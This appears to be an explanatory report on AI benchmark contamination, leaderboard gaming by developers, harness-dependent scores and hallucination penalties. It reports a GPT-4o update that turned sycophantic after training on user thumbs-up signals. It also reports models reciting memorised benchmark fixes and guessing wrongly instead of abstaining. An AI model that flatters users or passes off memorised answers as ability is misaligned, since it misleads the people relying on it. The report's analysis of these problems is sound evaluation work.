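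The equivalent study for language models found a less even pattern. GSM8k is a popular set of school mathematics problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write more than a thousand new problems of matching difficulty, called GSM1k. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and several families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse at almost every size. Models that were better at reproducing the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorisation. Many of the strongest models had little or no drop.

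Newer studies often use questions written after the model was trained. MathArena (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. It found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school competition, which developers often used to report scores when they launched models.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

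The best-documented recent case involves SWE-bench, a 2023 coding benchmark built from bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the bug report and the unrepaired code, and its fix must pass tests the model cannot see. OpenAI had engineers check 1,699 of these tasks, kept 500, and published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this version soon became standard in launch announcements.

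In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that many of the remaining tasks were faulty. Engineers reviewed the 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description had not asked for. In one task, any fix failed unless it contained a function named "get_annotation", although the bug report never mentioned that name. Other tests checked for fixes to bugs that the description did not mention.

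The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because a model had trouble with them. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that could not pass any of those honestly could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left to tell good models apart.

The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the real project had added it in a later version. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points. The best score in the industry had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, so inside knowledge of these tasks could add about as much to a score as half a year of progress.

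OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5 was given the answers and had up to 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorised, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the fix.

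This is strong evidence that all three had seen some of the material, but it does not show how many points each gained. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) came closer to comparing old and new tests. They gave models only the bug report and asked which file contained the fault. The highest accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside SWE-bench. Some of that difference may reflect how famous the projects are, since training data will include more about popular software whether or not it appears in a benchmark.

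OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software work. Its evidence does not fully support this, because it did not publish a comparison of the same models' scores on old and fresh tasks. It also had a competitive interest, since the 80.9% score belonged to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But it reported the problem in its own models first, and printed the fixes that models had recited next to the originals.

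The case is weaker evidence of developers' motives, because open-source code is valuable training material whether or not a benchmark draws on it. A company could contaminate its model without thinking about a leaderboard. Either way, buyers cannot tell how much of the score would carry over to their own code.

OpenAI recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Using its questioning method, it found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model recited a complete fix. By September the company was featuring other tests. Those listed near the top of its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement include Terminal-Bench 4.0 and ARC-AGI-3, but neither version of SWE-bench.

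### How many tasks it takes to reach first place

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, worked out how much of a benchmark a developer would have to train on to cheat. They treat a leaderboard that combines many tasks as an election in which each task is a voter who ranks the models. Training a model on a task's questions is like bribing that voter to move the model up the ballot while leaving the other models in the same order.

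How many bribes a developer needs depends on how the leaderboard combines the votes. If it averages scores over m tasks, the developer has to make up

m × (leader's average − own average)

and the cheapest way is to train on the tasks where the model has most room to improve. Take a ten-task benchmark on which the leader averages 80% and a rival averages 70%. The rival needs 100 points in total. If its two worst scores are 40% and 50%, perfect scores on those two tasks would bring 60 and 50 points, and it would take first place after training on a fifth of the benchmark.

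A leaderboard can also rank models by mean win rate, which is the share of models that a given model matches or beats on each task, averaged across tasks. A jump from 40% to 100% on one task then counts only for the number of rivals overtaken, so a few large gains are not enough. Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the set of tasks that requires the least effort is NP-hard under this rule, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. This gives a leaderboard only limited protection, because real benchmarks are small enough for ordinary software to find the exact answer.

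They did so for MMLU, the knowledge test from Singh and colleagues' training experiment, and for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The table shows how many tasks a typical model would have to train on to come first.

| How the leaderboard combines tasks | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
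| Matching each rival on at least half the tasks | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

These figures make rigging look harder than it would be for a serious contender, because the typical model on either leaderboard is far from the top. When MMLU models are ranked by average score, three of the 22 (14%) could come first by training on five subjects or fewer, including the existing leader, which needs no training. Under mean win rate, only the existing leader (5%) meets that limit. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models could come first by training on five tasks or fewer when ranked by average score, and 22 when ranked by mean win rate.

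The calculation assumes that training on a task raises the score on that task to 100% and changes nothing else. Gordienko and colleagues say this overstates the benefit of cheating, since leaked questions often help only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks. But it may also understate the benefit, because training on one mathematics subject will probably help with another.

With mean win rate, however, adding or removing a third model can change which of two others ranks higher. HELM, Stanford University's family of leaderboards, began with mean win rate but moved to average scores for its HELM Capabilities board in 2025, partly for this reason. The Artificial Analysis index is also an average, the type of score that concentrated gains can move most easily. None of this shows that any company has rigged a suite.

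### One model, two scores

A developer can also raise a score without further training by changing the software around the model, often called a harness, which passes the task to the model and controls what the model remembers. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions that the non-profit foundation ARC Prize launched in March 2026. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with first-time human players.

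ARC Prize's standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose what notes to keep. In July, when its best model had an official score of 7.8%, OpenAI examined some of the games and found that the setup was discarding the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long.

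OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the model's reasoning and had long histories summarised instead of cut. The model also wrote about a sixth as much text. Anthropic's model became the official leader that month with 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The two companies' scores do not show which model was stronger, because they come from different games and different setups.

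According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used one setup without company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. In September it began to publish results from both setups, calling the second the Provider Adapter. The table gives the results for four later models. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other standard scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the news site Paktechstan.

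| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the company's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, gave Fable 79% on the standard setup, which would still put it ahead. ARC Prize's summary table has a single ARC-AGI-3 column, which lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without naming the setup. Fable's figure must come from the adapted setup, because its standard score is much lower.

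Both setups measure something useful. OpenAI says it already uses the two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, so the adapted setup's higher score is closer to what its customers get. The adapted setup was also cheaper for GPT-6 Astra, at about $17,000 against $26,000 with the model reasoning as long as it could. The standard setup is better for comparing models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize adds that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with it.

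Comparing scores from different setups can exaggerate progress. The launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave a score of 99.9%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the benchmark's own software returned 62.7%. Comparing 99.9% with July's 7.8% gives a gain of 92 points. With the standard setup for both, the gain was 55 points, which is still enormous for two months.

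Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further by changing only the software around existing models. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* describes how they had the models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and plan with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99%. When the first model scored below 80 on a game, the second also played it and the team kept the higher score, which is a mild form of the selection that inflates Arena ratings. The result covers only the public games, which anyone can study while designing a harness, and ARC Prize has not verified it.

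Hidden games are a check on that sort of preparation. ARC Prize compares scores on public tasks with scores on "semi-private" ones, which it shows to the companies' systems during testing but does not publish. For ARC-AGI-3, it expects models to do better on the semi-private games because the public ones are harder. On the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol instead scored higher on the public games, with 13.3% against 7.8%. Overfitting could explain the gap, but with only 25 public games, so could two or three lucky results. ARC Prize allows a difference of 15 points before it doubts a submitted result.

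### When the order of the models can be trusted

The best defence of fixed benchmarks starts from the ImageNet result. Absolute scores were too high, but anyone who had picked a model by its rank would have picked well, and the researchers who competed for rank had built better models. Newer tests also provide evidence for this. ARC Prize's table gives results on both of its older puzzle tests for 37 models listed between June and November 2026. All 37 scored lower on the harder ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and the 16 that scored at least 95% on ARC-AGI-1 were the only ones to score above 80% on ARC-AGI-2.

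Model rankings did not carry over perfectly, as Kimi K3 was 7 points ahead of Grok 4.6 on ARC-AGI-1 but almost 7 points behind on ARC-AGI-2. The second test was also not really fresh, since developers had known its format for more than a year. Stronger evidence comes from ARC Prize's annual competition, where programs face puzzles that only a few trusted people have seen. Faisal reports that the winning score on those puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Memorised answers cannot explain this rise, though it may reflect improvement in solving this type of puzzle more than in reasoning generally.

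Whether a ranking survives depends on how evenly the models' scores are inflated. For any two models,

gap in published scores = real gap + (inflation of A − inflation of B)

If two models' scores are both 10 points too high, their order is still right. But if model A is really 2 points better than model B and B's score is inflated by 5 points more, B comes out 3 points ahead. The ImageNet models had fairly similar opportunities for inflated scores, because developers trained them on a separate, shared set of photographs and the test could influence them mainly through repeated choices between designs.

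Language models trained on the open web do not meet that condition. Each company collects its own text, decides how carefully to remove test questions, and chooses its own practice material for post-training. As a result, some model families lost up to 8% on GSM1k, while others lost almost nothing. Differences of that size would not change the order of models 20 points apart, but they could reorder models 2 points apart, as leading models often are.

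Removing the test questions from the training data would not make comparisons between models completely fair. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe a problem they call training on the test task, in which a developer trains a model on the type of question a benchmark uses, but not on the benchmark's own questions. This model may beat an equally able one that has not had this practice, and it will have the same advantage on new questions of that type. The researchers propose training every model on the same practice material before comparing them.

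Testing on fresh questions also doesn't change the scoring rule. If a new set of trivia questions were scored the same way as SimpleQA, o4-mini would probably again rank just ahead of GPT-5-thinking-mini despite making many more errors, and in a replication study that result would count in the benchmark's favour.

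## Documented cases inside AI companies

For a handful of decisions since late 2024 about how to train or release a model, there are company statements, leaked memos and interviews with employees as well as test scores. Test scores alone cannot show why a company made those decisions. The other records can show that a leaderboard influenced a decision, and occasionally that someone meant it to, but not how often this happens. Journalists investigate failures and disputes, and people are unlikely to leak that a team ignored a leaderboard. Many of the people quoted also had a decision to defend or a grievance.

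### Llama 4 on Arena

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. In a passage quoted by Willison, the company praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and added that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on Arena, then called LMArena. That score put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena was not the one developers could download. Meta's fine print described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta Llama 4 Maverick benchmarks gaming* (2025). In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first reported that Maverick itself was second, then added a correction after noticing that the ranking belonged to the experimental version. Many buyers probably missed the distinction too, since an experienced reviewer did.

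Two days after the release, Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its rules. It also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. In these, the Arena version consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When Arena ranked the downloadable Maverick, it came 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

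The Maverick case shows that Meta tuned a version of its model to win votes and advertised the result. Together with the 27 private variants that Singh and colleagues counted, it also suggests that Meta worked hard to improve its rank. But people who downloaded Maverick did not get the tuned version. The tuning misled them about the product without changing it, much as a law school could keep weaker test scores out of its ranking by placing those students in a part-time programme. No one has shown that the Arena version was less truthful than the downloadable one.

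Meta answered that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out in the company's favour that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models, and that the entry's name included "Experimental". That is a reasonable defence against the charge of breaking the rules, but a weak one against the charge of misleading buyers. Arena shares the blame. It ranked a model that was not publicly available, then wrote a few weeks later, in its reply to Singh and colleagues, that it had always published results only for publicly available models.

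Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the company's vice-president for generative AI, denied it. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit". In remarks quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

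By LeCun's account, the practice went beyond Arena. This is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, since a company can choose the best version for each test without training any of them on the questions. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* shows that LeCun was unhappy with Meta's wider AI operation and was leaving to found a start-up, but on Arena, at least, his remark agrees with Meta's own fine print. LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". The benchmark results, which put the model in second place for a few days, seem to have badly damaged the standing of the people responsible, although Zuckerberg may have been reacting as much to the model's poor reception.

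### Contractors and a coding leaderboard

In July 2025, according to a summary by the training company AI CERTs, *Business Insider* reported that contractors had worked on training-data projects meant to raise the rank of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on a coding leaderboard. They allegedly used prompts that resembled the tasks on WebDev Arena, where users vote between websites built by models. Critics called this "hillclimbing", which means making repeated small changes to raise one score.

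If the report is right, this is a closer link between a leaderboard and training than anyone has documented for Llama 4, because the rank determined what material the contractors produced. Arena's chief executive argued that collecting data through contractors is a normal part of developing a model. The argument has some merit, since a model that practises building the websites people ask for may become a better tool for web developers, and xAI's customers would benefit from its interest in the leaderboard. Distinguishing this from gaming would require Grok's results on other programming work before and after the project. The case concerns coding skill, so it has little bearing on honesty.

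### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of a released model becoming less honest began with ChatGPT's users. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users immediately complained that it flattered them. When one user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

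OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. In post-training, the company scores each reply with several reward signals, including whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

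An example with invented numbers shows how changing the weights can make a flattering reply score higher than a frank one. Suppose the main signal scores the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If feedback has a weight of 20%, the frank reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. The two are equal at 37.5%, so a developer who raises the weight gradually may see no problem until the preferred reply changes.

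For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then gave these to some users in A/B tests, which compare how people respond to different versions. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

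The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and said it felt off. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers had doubts, that it launched the update anyway because users in the trial liked it, and that this "was the wrong call". OpenAI says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the *Times* that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. People who doubted the release therefore had only their impressions to weigh against favourable numbers. OpenAI did test for hallucination and deception, but it had mostly used the results to track progress, not to stop a launch. After withdrawing the release, it promised that such problems could block a launch even when user tests looked good.

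Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI restored a version from March, called GG, which Altman's own comments implied was also too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI therefore knowingly accepted some flattery to keep abilities it could measure. The *Times* does not connect those gains to any public leaderboard.

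### Did Arena play a part?

Neither of OpenAI's two statements about the GPT‑4o update mentions a leaderboard. The earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change may reduce flattery that users soon tire of, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and users can stay satisfied with a wrong answer.

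GPT-4o's training was indirectly connected to Arena, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. OpenAI was showing ChatGPT users pairs of answers millions of times a day and recording which they preferred. It trained GPT-4o heavily on these choices before the model's original release in May 2024. People who worked on the model said early versions showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. But when OpenAI entered one anonymously on Arena, it did far better than expected, and GPT-4o went to the top of the leaderboard with a record score.

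Engineers kept using the same signals for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. The method is close to the one Wen and colleagues used in their experiment on misleading answers.

Arena's voters helped persuade OpenAI that the method worked, a year before it went wrong. But no leaderboard is known to have caused the flattery in the April update. OpenAI had its own measure of how often users preferred one model to another. Managers also tracked GPT-4o's effect on the number of daily users, which the *Journal* says they celebrated in company meetings. One person who worked on the model called the effect a "'wow' bump". Given such encouraging results from its own product, OpenAI would very likely have continued in the same direction without Arena.

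### A leaderboard named in a memo

In December 2025, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". According to the *Journal*, this was an example of what the company could achieve by making better use of user signals, which Altman called its number one priority. The memo is unusually direct evidence of intent because the head of a leading developer was giving employees a position on a named leaderboard as a goal. Altman also tied that goal to the kind of training signal that had contributed to the GPT-4o failure eight months earlier.

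The memo declared a "code red", an eight-week effort to improve ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI on Arena the month before, but OpenAI also had larger commercial worries. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) report in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* that Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million, while visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen for a second month that year. A former OpenAI researcher told them that losing the lead in raw performance to Google could destroy OpenAI's business of selling access to its models. Altman seems to have treated Arena as a visible sign of whether people preferred ChatGPT to its rivals, which OpenAI needed for its business.

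OpenAI moved resources on a large scale during the code red. It postponed work on advertising, shopping and, to a lesser extent, agents, and Altman wanted to pause the video generator Sora. This fits the prediction that a company shifts staff and attention towards the measure it is trying to raise. But the projects that lost out were other products, and nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI took people away from work on honesty. Fidji Simo, who ran its products, wanted to make ChatGPT faster and more reliable.

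The effect on released models is also unclear. GPT-5.2 appeared within days, and Kahn and colleagues report that it put OpenAI back at the top of many closely watched benchmarks. But Simo said the model had been in development for months, so the memo can't have had much influence on how OpenAI trained it. Executives overruled some employees who had asked for more time to improve the model, which is better evidence that OpenAI rushed the release than that it changed the training.

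In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Tangermann took the memo to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy, but the quoted passages do not establish that. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of user signals, and OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep those signals from having too much influence. Outsiders could check these claims only by measuring sycophancy in the models released before and after the code red. The memo shows that a leaderboard mattered to OpenAI's leadership, but not that users got a less honest model as a result.

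### FrontierMath and o3

Developers can also influence a benchmark by paying for it. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that it kept mostly unpublished so that models could not learn the answers. On 20 December OpenAI said its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of them, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports. The previous best was 2.0%.

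On the same day, a revised version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support. In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to this and reported that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Their non-disclosure agreements were meant to keep the problems secret, and most had assumed that only Epoch AI would use the problems.

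Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of the deal with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the source of its funding. It asked before the benchmark's November announcement and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

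In reply to the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that the group should have negotiated harder for openness and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. He also presented the 50-problem set as a safeguard that allowed independent checks. But Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote that the set was still under development and that the group had not yet verified o3's score, though he personally believed the score was legitimate.

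Even if OpenAI kept a promise not to train on the problems, it would still have an advantage over its competitors. Commenters on the post pointed out that a developer with the answers can test successive trial models and keep whichever design scores best, without putting any of the problems into the training data. A competitor that has to ask Epoch AI for each result cannot do this nearly as often. An OpenAI researcher denied that the company had done this, stating that FrontierMath had not guided the development of o1 or o3 at all. Nobody outside the company can confirm the denial, but there is no evidence against it.

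After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%, some 15 points below the score OpenAI had announced in December. The gap is too large to be chance, but it could have causes other than OpenAI training o3 on the answers. The released o3 was not the same model as the one announced, OpenAI may have let its model compute for longer, and Epoch AI used a newer and larger set of problems. Whatever the cause, customers who expected the announced performance were disappointed, as Llama 4's customers had been.

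*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats FrontierMath and Llama 4 as signs that well-funded companies use benchmarks for their own ends, but concedes that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard or impossible to prove. The evidence is stronger for Llama 4, where Meta's own materials show that it tuned a version to please a leaderboard's voters. For FrontierMath, the documents establish a conflict of interest and a failure to disclose it, but not whether either affected the model. The disclosure has since improved. Our World in Data, which publishes FrontierMath results, tells readers that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested.

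### Releasing a less agreeable model

Examples of developers accepting a lower benchmark score are hard to find. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini, which scored slightly lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA but made far fewer errors. Its replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025 may be another example, although that case concerns user approval more than leaderboard rank.

OpenAI described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with fewer emojis. It also pushed back more against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that October that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. OpenAI was evidently willing to make its main product less flattering, even though its own tests had shown how much users liked flattery.

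Many users objected that GPT-5 was cold, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Altman soon made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned all employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he also said that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

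OpenAI only partly reversed the change. The same month, it announced that another update had cut by 65% the share of replies that fell short of its mental health guidelines, but it also let customers choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot. The company retreated in response to complaints and user numbers. A leaderboard that rewarded honesty would have given the people defending GPT-5 a favourable number to cite in reply.

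## What happened when an index began to penalise wrong answers

If Kalai and colleagues are right about scoring rules, developers should build more cautious models once a prominent leaderboard penalises wrong answers. On 16 November 2025, Artificial Analysis published AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises them, and in January 2026 it added the test to its Intelligence Index. This is close to a natural experiment, in which researchers compare people's behaviour before and after an outside event changes their incentives, but it has no control group because the index ranks every leading developer.

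### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A software agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has a short, exact answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the grading model marks "24.8" as correct and "25" as partly correct.

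Models have to answer from memory, without searching the web. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. This instruction is a looser version of the open rubric because it doesn't give a number for the penalty.

Artificial Analysis reports accuracy and two other measures:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

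A model that gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on the other 30, has a net score of 10 and a hallucination rate of 50%. This rate means that the model gave a false answer to half the questions it failed to get right, not that half its answers were false.

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch had a net score above zero, the score a program would have got by answering "I don't know" to every question. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.

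The same program would have had a perfect hallucination rate, so a weak model can come first on that measure by refusing nearly every question. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. None of the models tested at launch came close to refusing everything. One attempted 42% of the questions, and the others all attempted at least 65%.

### What honesty is worth in the index

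Before January 2026, the Intelligence Index combined ten tests, none of which took points off for a wrong answer. Version 4.0 replaced three of them with others, including AA-Omniscience. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counted for 6.25% of the index, and the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate, for another 6.25%. GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 51 points, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5.0, which gives accuracy 10% and non-hallucination 5%.

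Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions and would get 10% of the rest right by guessing. Always guessing raises its accuracy to 46%, but also raises its hallucination rate to 100%, because it never abstains. The table shows how many index points each strategy earns, and the last column shows how many it would earn if accuracy carried the whole 15% weight.

| Strategy | Version 4.0 | Version 5.0 | Accuracy alone |
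|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 2.9 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Abstain when unsure | 8.75 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Abstain on everything | 6.25 | 5.0 | 0 |

Under either version, this model scores much higher by admitting what it doesn't know, though guessing would score higher if only accuracy counted. But a program that knows nothing and always abstains also beats the model that always guesses, which is hard to defend in a measure of intelligence.

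The example compares extremes. In practice a model will be fairly sure of some answers and have only a faint idea of others. Artificial Analysis doesn't state how sure a model should be before it answers, but the weights imply a threshold. For a model that has made no errors so far, one more answer raises the index if its chance of being right is greater than

B / (A × (1 − c) + B)

Here A is the weight on accuracy, B is the weight on non-hallucination, and c is the share of questions the model already gets right. With c at 40%, the threshold was 62.5% under version 4.0 and is 45% under version 5.0. The net score, which subtracts one point per error, has a threshold of 50% for every model. So Artificial Analysis gave the test more weight in October but also made guessing more attractive.

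The hallucination rate can also penalise a model for learning something, because abstentions count in its denominator. A model with 40 right answers, 50 wrong and ten abstentions earns 3.54 points under version 4.0. If it learns the answer to one of the ten questions it skipped, its accuracy rises, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 50 out of 60 to 50 out of 59, and its score falls to 3.52. Version 5.0 removes this small flaw for this model, though not for every model, and the net score doesn't have it.

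Most of the index still doesn't reward abstaining. HLE-Diamond, the other knowledge test, counts for 10% and gives no credit for "I don't know". AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, counts for 15% and lets a model abandon an impossible task, but the instructions warn it not to do so "to escape difficulty". Artificial Analysis gives a reason for such a difference in its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), arguing that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in other work, such as writing a new software feature.

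Artificial Analysis also runs a stricter test of legal work, which is not part of the index. The test gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement. This extends the penalty to long documents, where Velldal doubted it could work.

### Rates on the original questions

The table shows how models from four companies did on the original 6,000 questions. The November figures come from the launch of the test and from reports on Gemini 3 Pro, which came out days later. Most of the April figures come from Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience*. The June figures are from arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a personal blog post that quotes Artificial Analysis.

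| Company | Model | Date of figure | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 88% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | about 50% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | November 2025 | 64% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 17% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | November 2025 | 81% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 51% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 86% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 48% |
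| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 36% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 48% |

The 81% rate that some accounts give GPT-5.1 belongs to its predecessor, GPT-5. GPT-5.1 had a net score above zero, so it gave more right answers than wrong ones, and no model at launch had an accuracy above 39%. Even at 39% accuracy, it would have answered fewer than 39 of every 100 questions wrongly, out of the 61 it didn't get right. Its rate must therefore have been below 64%, which is consistent with 51% but rules out 81%.

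The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on a reported fall of 38 points from Gemini 3 Pro, and the April results support it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a net score of 33 and accuracy no higher than Gemini 3 Pro's 56%, so it got at most about 23% of the questions wrong. That puts its rate at about 52% or lower.

Not every published rate is reliable. An Artificial Analysis results page from March 2026 listed a rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus. If that were right, the model's net score would equal its accuracy, about 36, and it would have led the April ranking, where the top score was 33. The table stops in June because Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the grading of this test in August.

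Google's result is the most encouraging. The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro had come first on the net score despite its high hallucination rate. Its successor was almost as accurate, at about 55%, but answered only 22% of all questions wrongly, down from roughly 39%. Most of the answers it stopped giving must have been bad guesses. The change added about 2.3 points under version 4.0 of the index, although the older model still ranked slightly higher on accuracy alone.

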